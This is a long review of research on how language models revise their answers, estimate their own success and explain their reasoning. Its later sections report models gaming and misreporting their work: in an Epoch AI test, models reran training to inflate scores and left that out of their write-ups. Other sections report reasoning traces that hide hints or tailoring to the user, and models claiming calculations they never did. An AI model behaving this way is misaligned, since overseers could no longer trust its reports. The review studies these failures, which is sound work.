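An appendix gives results for two newer models on the maths task only. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, which could be noise, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The study did not test the stronger models of late 2026.

Part of the harm came from the instructions. In the second request, Tao and colleagues attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator" and told the models to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead asked for a change only where the models found a specific error, the models revised far fewer film ratings and did less harm, though still some.

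The human gains also call for some caution. On average, people's first ratings were worse than any model's, which left them more room to improve. The three best people, though, started level with the best model and still improved. People also revised one another's answers. If the human averages include those revisions, as the paper's figures on agreement between annotators do, some of the improvement came from a second opinion.

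### Whether rereading adds information

Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure with an argument about information. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the correct answer and $A$ the model's first answer. The model produced $A$ from the question, its own weights and some random numbers. For that same model, $A$ therefore carries no independent evidence about the truth:

$$P(Y \mid X, A) = P(Y \mid X)$$

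An answer from someone better informed would be different, because it could bring in knowledge that the model lacks.

The equation is correct, but it describes a reasoner that has already worked out everything the question implies. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 91. The question already determines the answer, and the model only has to compute it. Finding 7 and 13 may take several tries, while confirming that 7 × 13 = 91 takes one multiplication. A model that proposed 7 and 12 could discover its error by multiplying them. If the argument ruled this out, it would also rule out any benefit from thinking longer before answering, and people could never catch their own mistakes by rereading their work.

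The measurements do not settle the question either. Tao and colleagues express the effect of revision in bits but calculate it from the model's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as $\log_2(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.26$ bits. A result of zero shows that revision didn't help, but the cause could be poor checking rather than missing information.

If checking is what matters, revision should help most where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with satisfiability problems, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. With 20 variables there are about a million possible settings, but checking one takes only a single pass through the conditions. The paper compared these problems with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.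 No model had outside help. The "lost" columns give the share of right first answers that revision turned into wrong ones.

| Model | Satisfiability | Lost | Humanity's Last Exam | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 11% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 1% | 13.5% → 20% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
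| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro for the exam) | 97% → 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 27% |

On the satisfiability problems, the second pass corrected about two thirds of the errors and made almost no right answers wrong, as expected if a model checks its answer and changes it only when a condition fails. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected a slightly larger number of wrong answers. These models scored so low that many of their original right answers were probably lucky guesses, and their revisions look like further guesses.

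Within BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, gains were also larger on the tasks that two language-model judges had rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt that used the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from extra thinking in general. But a fresh attempt would probably have lost more of the right answers on the satisfiability problems.

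### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A model can detect many of its mistakes and still gain nothing from revising. In Tao and colleagues' maths task, the five models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish between the two. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 16 right answers and changes 40 wrong ones. If 40% of those 40 changes are correct, it gains 16 right answers, and its score stays at 800.

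To test error correction separately from error detection, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right, without giving the solution. This made the models 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than when they revised without being told. Much of the gain came from models keeping their right answers, which they did at least 97% of the time. A random choice among the three remaining options would fix a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, but Mistral Large and Llama fixed only 17%. Those two often kept an answer after being told it was wrong, or replaced it with another wrong one.

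Models also find errors in others' work more easily than in their own. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, planted errors in 968 dialogues in which an assistant used software tools. The 12 models they tested were much worse at detecting and repairing their own earlier mistakes than at diagnosing someone else's dialogue.

Small models have trouble writing hints to correct their own mistakes, even when they are given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong reasoning and the right answer, and asked each for a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The models then tried again using their own hints. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average, even though they retried only the questions they had failed. Longer hints tended to help less, and many repeated themselves or invented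 continuations of the problem.

Forcing a model's self-criticism into a fixed format doesn't solve this. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to assign each failure to one of five types of error before retrying. It answered 38 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 50 when it criticised itself freely, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.059). In 96 of its first 100 diagnoses, it attributed the failure to the format of the answer and left the reasoning unexamined.

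A task with many possible answers makes it easier to see whether a revision fixes the fault it was meant to fix. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had models write trick questions for a psychological test. In one existing question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question.

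The researchers tested GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek's reasoning model and two Llama models. Three language-model judges first identified the failed questions, so the models revised with help. The models then explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for themselves and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

A second try without any reflection would produce most of that gain. If new attempts succeed as often as first ones, retrying the failed 77% adds 0.77 × 23 ≈ 18 points, for a total of 41%. When models had to invent questions from scratch, they reached 28%, slightly below the 31% expected from the same calculation. When they could adapt known riddles, they reached 60%, above the expected 49%, so the advice or the judges' verdicts may have helped there.

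Failed retries had the same kind of fault as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if faults were distributed at random. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test, and then submitted the same riddle with the same justification on its second attempt. The judges' labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters, so the exact rates are uncertain.

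### Training models to correct themselves

The experiments so far mostly rely on instructing a model to revise, but training can instead reward it for revising well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which correctly answered 52.6% of competition maths problems at first and 41.4% after revising. Revising corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

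Training on examples of successful corrections was not enough. With one version, second answers were still 14 points worse than first answers. With another, they were 1.8 points better, mainly because the model changed fewer right answers. Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. A model can also do well in training by giving its best answer first and repeating it, without learning to revise.

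The SCoRe method trains a model on its own pairs of attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. The reported 15.6-point improvement is the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain from first answer to second and the original model's 11.2-point loss.

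Later research also trained models to judge their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. The proof-writing model could fix flaws that a separate verifier pointed out. But when it assessed its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found errors.

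To build the verifier, experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and a model learned to predict those scores. A verifier could predict the right score while inventing the errors behind it, so the researchers trained a further model to check that the reported errors were real. The proof writer then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it, and received the reward

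$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{assessment}}$ is high when the model scores its own proof close to the verifier's score and the faults the model lists are real. The table shows the reward for four extreme cases.

| Proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |
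| Fundamentally flawed | 0, with the real faults listed | 0.24 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Complete | 1, with an accurate assessment | 1 |

In training, the model received a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and a much higher reward for fixing the flaw before submitting. After training, it could revise a proof repeatedly until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. On 31 problems from a mathematical olympiad shortlist, the verifier's scores for the proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight.

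Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These scores also depended on extensive sampling. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each, then refined the best for up to 16 rounds. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs, which is useful when nobody knows the answer.

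Models may take longer to learn to check their answers than to solve problems. *FABSVer* (2026) trains a model to solve a maths problem and verify the solution in one pass, and describes an early "free-riding" stage before the model is forced to learn to verify.

### Do reflections in reasoning traces change answers?

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought, called a trace, before they answer. They often reach an answer partway through and then continue with phrases that suggest double-checking. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the answer, using 3,427 traces on maths problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral Small and Qwen3-8B. Another model then marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer.

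More than 90% of the reflections between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the trace and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures understate how much checking matters, because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a first complete answer. If a model catches an arithmetic slip mid-calculation, its first answer is counted as correct. A gain of a few percentage points can also remove a sizeable share of the remaining errors, such as 15% of them when accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. A check that confirms a right answer has also worked, even though it changes nothing.

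The same study found that reflections are useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on traces cut off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest traces were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that longer traces show more than one route to a solution.

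### Revising from exact feedback

Outside checks can replace a model's unreliable judgement of its own work. Programmers run code on test cases and compare its output with the expected result. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to check the steps of a proof during training.

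Lean's result follows entirely from the statement and the proof, so strictly speaking it adds no more information than rereading them does. Its advantage is reliability. A customer's complaint or a server's response, by contrast, can contain facts that thought alone could not have revealed. Tests still miss errors in cases they don't cover, and Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

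Feedback also has to be specific enough to act on. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong models failed to repair their code when they saw the test cases but not the desired outcomes.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) examined how models revise their answers when feedback is correct and complete. Models had to write text of an exact length that included certain phrases, put required words in set positions, or follow rules about sentences, such as writing a fixed number of them without certain words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text had 107 words, the target was 100 and the model should delete 7. Each of 19 models attempted 1,440 tasks, with up to eight revisions per task. The table shows how often seven of the models met every requirement.

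| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback is enough for them on tasks like these. It wasn't enough for many other models, and size did not predict which ones. Llama 3.1 8B was much better than Qwen3 32B at hitting an exact length. When Llama and three models of similar size revised identical drafts, Llama succeeded 43 to 77 percentage points more often than the other three, so better first drafts do not explain its success.

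Weaker models often failed to make the edit that a correct instruction called for. Jiang and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten the same texts by different amounts. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request they tested between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Other models correctly lengthened or shortened the texts, but by too much or too little.

Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Runs with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. To test whether seeing earlier drafts kept models stuck, the researchers deleted them and left only the current draft and its feedback. On the length task, this raised the chance of writing something new at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and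 49 for GLM-4 9B. But only 22% of Llama's runs and 8% of GLM's went on to meet every requirement, gains of 11 and 5 percentage points.

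## Estimating one's own success before, during and after a task

Few tasks come with a program that lists every remaining fault, so an agent that has repaired some code or tidied a room usually has to judge for itself whether the job is done. Its user may also want an estimate before the work starts. *Self-assessment* is a system's estimate of whether it will succeed, is succeeding or has succeeded. When these estimates are stated as probabilities, they can be too high overall, and they can also fail to distinguish the tasks that go wrong from those that go well. Correcting one of these problems may not correct the other.

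### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates at all three stages from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate instance of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

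Before the coding agent started, this estimator received the task description and the existing code. During the work, it received the agent's steps so far at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it received the finished *patch*, the proposed change to the code. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | After looking for bugs |
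|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Kaddour and colleagues call this *agentic overconfidence*. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

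Favouritism towards a model's own work does not seem to be the cause. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Kaddour and colleagues interpret GPT's ratings as self-preference. But both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT had solved more tasks, so they may have recognised better work.

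The estimates also distinguished poorly between solved and failed tasks. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the paper's 95% intervals.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

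In all three models, the estimate made before the task was slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than the ordinary estimate made afterwards, even though it was based on less information. None of these differences is statistically significant. They all point the same way, but this is only weak support, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

If the pattern is real, a plausible-looking patch may lead the estimator to give too little weight to the task's difficulty. One task required a setting for dark mode in a web browser. Before the work, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% and identified the main risk, that the agent would need the exact name of an option in another program and had no way to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator raised the chance to 82%, but the patch failed.

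Other researchers have also found that models have some skill at predicting their own success but are too confident. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes one such study, in which Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their success at better than chance, but that reasoning models did so no better than others.

Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the work, the mean estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. This brought GPT's estimate closer to its true success rate and took Claude's below its own. But the drop did little to distinguish the tasks that would fail, because estimates fell about as much on tasks the agents went on to solve as on those they failed. Claude's fell by 46 points on the solved tasks and by 38 on the failed ones. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC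 rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the other two, but with only 22 solved tasks the rise could easily be noise.

### What asking for bugs adds

Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a fault that an ordinary review had missed. One failed patch was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier with its search results. The ordinary estimator rated the one-line addition as sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking estimator traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

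The prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. However, when agents fail most of the time, anything that lowers all the estimates will reduce this error, whether or not it helps identify the failures. For GPT, the prompt mostly just lowered all the estimates, by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones.

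A user with a record of past estimates and outcomes can get the same effect without a second review. The usual method, *Platt scaling*, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into more realistic ones. One common form works on the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'} = a\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + b$$

Here $q$ is the stated probability, $q'$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the record. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1.61$, an estimate of 60% becomes 23%, 73% becomes 35% and 85% becomes 53%. Platt scaling gave GPT's ordinary estimates a calibration error of 0.01, far lower than the 0.30 from the bug-seeking prompt. The 0.01 is probably too low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 35% for each of 100 new tasks would miss the observed success rate by about 4 percentage points (0.04) on average, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks.

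Recalibration rescales the estimates without changing their order, so it cannot improve discrimination. A failing patch that got 85% still ranks above a working one that got 60%. The estimator has to learn something about the patches to reverse that order. The prompt asking for bugs may have helped the other two models do this. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Neither improvement in AUROC is statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini), so this needs a larger test. A user can also combine the two methods by asking for bugs and then recalibrating the resulting estimates.

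### Household agents that miss setbacks

Unlike a coding agent, whose files stay as it left them, an agent in a home also has to notice when an action has failed or earlier work has been undone, because a door can stick or a cup can slip. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Several of these come from the leading companies' newest families, but the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

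Each model controlled a simulated person in 100 household tasks, ranging from waving to finding some bread, eating it and then reading a book. At every turn the model received one first-person image, a text description of the person's state and the visible objects, and a record of its past actions. In about half of the runs, the simulator disrupted the task at least once. It could make a door fail to open, stop a walk halfway, knock an object out of the person's hand or turn the lights back on. The model received no notice of these disturbances and had to detect them from the next image and description.

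Before starting, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet. At each turn, it reported which it had met so far, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and what final result it now expected. Afterwards, it reported which requirements it had met. It also gave a probability that each report was exactly right.

All eight models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when they had made none. In GPT-6 Luna's case, 71% of the false reports involved the wrong object. One model that had to eat bread picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In just over half of its false reports, GPT-6.1 Terra counted an action whose conditions it had not met, such as sitting down with the door open when the task required closing it first.

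The models also missed setbacks. After a disturbance knocked bread to the floor, one model took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating. The bread was in plain view and the agent's hunger had not changed, but the model reported progress with 88% confidence. DeepSeek correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, but reported no change when the mop fell on the next turn. It was 99% confident in both reports.

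Errors like these built up, and late in a run the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. When a model revised its forecast after a false report, its expected completion rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. Overall, revisions made forecasts much more accurate, but the models left the forecast unchanged 87.5% of the time, usually still predicting complete success.

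### Why hindsight helped in the home but not in the code

For all eight models, the report after the task was more accurate than the forecast before it. The coding study found the opposite tendency, but it measured discrimination (how well the estimates separate successes from failures), and the household results are mixed on that measure.

| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
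|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

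Calibration improved after the task, though only slightly for Terra. Discrimination rose in five models and fell in three, but with 100 tasks per model, most of these changes could be due to chance.

Accuracy and discrimination can move in opposite directions. In the first section's example, the agent gave a 90% chance of success to four tasks that succeeded and 70% to six that failed, which is a perfect AUROC of 1. But if a figure above 50% counts as predicting success, only four of the ten forecasts were right. Suppose that after the tasks the agent recognises three of the failures and gives them 10%, but gives the other seven tasks 90%. Seven of its estimates are now right, but its AUROC has fallen to 0.75 because the other three failures are tied with the successes.

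The two studies also asked for different probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues asked for the chance that the agent had succeeded, so a high estimate for a failed task was an error. Yang and colleagues asked for the chance that the model's report was right, so a model scored well if it correctly reported, with 95% confidence, that it had failed to eat the bread.

The available information probably matters at least as much. After a household task, the final image and description often show whether the lights are on or the key is on the table, while the forecast had to allow for disturbances that nobody could predict. The coding estimator could read the agent's changes but never saw them run, so it had to infer their effect from the code, and a plausible patch can mislead. The estimator was also a fresh instance, while the household model reviewed a full record of its own actions. Neither study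 varied these conditions separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The AUROCs are higher throughout on the household tasks than on SWE-bench Pro, but this does not show that newer models are better at estimating their own success. The household tasks ranged from waving a hand to long sequences with several goals, and it is easy to assign higher confidence to waving than to a long sequence. Few SWE-bench Pro tasks differ so clearly in difficulty.

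Yang and colleagues also recalibrated the models' confidence, fitting the curve on some tasks and scoring it on others. The error fell for every model and every type of report. For DeepSeek's forecasts before the task, for example, it fell from 0.55 to 0.13. In the most extreme case, Gemini's reports of progress, no change or setback, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.0003, because the corrected confidence was nearly the same for every report and matched Gemini's overall accuracy. But that confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, so it was almost useless for deciding which reports to check.

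### Giving agents something to check against

Looking at the result helps when it is visible, so a system could give its agent more to look at. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with asking the agent to take more care. The agents had to find and run specialised scientific models, for instance to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The main experiments used three sizes of Qwen3.5. In some runs, the agent also had to predict its own score, and its predictions were too high on average.

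The researchers varied how firmly the prompt asked the agent to verify its work, from no request at all to a ban on submitting an answer without convincing evidence. In runs with Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, the strictest prompt raised the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data from 19% to only 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the format. When the agents instead had a tool that scored their current answer, the share of runs that checked against reference data roughly tripled, results improved, and the gap between predicted and actual scores shrank sharply.

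The tool compared answers with the true solution, which no real user would have. Reading a score from a tool also doesn't make an agent better at judging its own work. But the result shows that agents will use a good check when one is available, and Wiedmann and colleagues suggest a set of solved examples as a realistic substitute. Full task instructions also made the predicted scores more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model, although its results were slightly worse overall.

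In one of their tasks, the Qwen models could answer about 97% of a set of astronomy questions without help, while a specialised astronomy model answered 67%. The agents still used the specialised model in 99.8% of runs and scored 69% on average. So an agent that overrates its finished work can also underuse what it already knows.

### Training on the final outcome

An agent can also practise predicting its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state its confidence at every step of a text game. When the game ended, each step earned a reward based on one minus its Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and result). This rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, and stating 80% earns 0.48.

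In ALFWorld, the game of household chores, four versions of this training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the reduction came from learning that success is rare. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful games, which are shorter than failed ones, so an agent that always stated 6% would have had almost no calibration error.

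Discrimination also improved, though less. Over the first three steps of a game, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. AUROC hardly changed when training rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still won about as many games as before.

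Hathidara then separated two skills that such figures combine. The trained agent was better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The first skill helps in deciding which tasks to hand to someone else, while the second would help an agent decide when to abandon an attempt and start again. In TextWorld, a text-adventure game, training did make the agent better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps, so the second skill may be learnable. These results come from single training runs of a weak model and do not show how much a frontier model would gain.

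A low estimate is also more useful if the agent knows the reason for it. A shopping agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because the customer forgot to give a size, and only the customer can supply the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.1, rate the clarity of the request separately from their confidence in the next action, which required no training. In a version of ALFWorld where half of the tasks lacked necessary details, the F1 score for asking for clarification at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence rating.

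### Research reports that overstate the results

An AI system usually gives the user a written account of its work rather than a probability of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train language models. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol apparently copied older techniques, and its method achieved 15% of the benchmark's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

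Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. The same thing happens when a planner picks the highest of many noisy scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described the models' techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had built on.

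Poor self-assessment cannot be the whole explanation, because the transcripts show that both models recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye do not settle how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, better calibration would not fix a report that leaves out what the model had already noticed.

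The newer models in the test had probably seen the paper in training, but their reports were still misleading. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the published method and did not credit the source, although it had searched the code provided for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, but that change contributed little to its score. Some reporting has improved between models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, notes a considerable gain in honesty, but the Epoch AI researchers still had to check every result themselves.

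## Whether models can report why they acted

The two models Epoch AI tested left something they had noticed out of their write-ups. Explanations can also be wrong because the model never had the relevant information. Suppose the agent from the first section deletes a folder and, when the administrator asks why, answers that nobody was using it.

This explanation could have three sources. One is the visible record, which shows that the agent looked up when the files last changed. Another is general knowledge, because people usually delete folders that nobody uses. The third is access to whatever in the network's activations led to the deletion command. The first two often give the right answer, but a colleague who read the log could have given the same one. They fail when the true cause is unusual and left no trace in the text. For example, the network might have reacted to the word "old"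 in the folder's name.

To show that a model has access to internal causes, an experimenter must know the cause, usually by creating it, and keep it out of any text the model can read. The model's report should then change when the cause does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds the stricter condition that the model must register its own state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and the model writes "I am thinking about love", they may only have made "love" the most likely next word.

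### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so a reader can't tell from the explanation that the model used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such help. Its explanation therefore came from general knowledge. An agent that saved such an explanation as a lesson would record a method it had not used.

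The reasoning a model writes out before its answer can also be misleading. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

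Tracing a computation like this took a few hours of human effort, even for a short prompt. To study thousands of answers, researchers instead ask multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint on 498 questions. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, the models acknowledged hints that gave the user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

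These rates depend on the counting method. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 changed answers, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

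Emails and files also influence agents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The models answered questions on topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees, with prompts that also revealed the user's leanings. This information came in the user's message or from a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Among answers that agreed with the user, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

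All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed each model's gap by at most 7 points.

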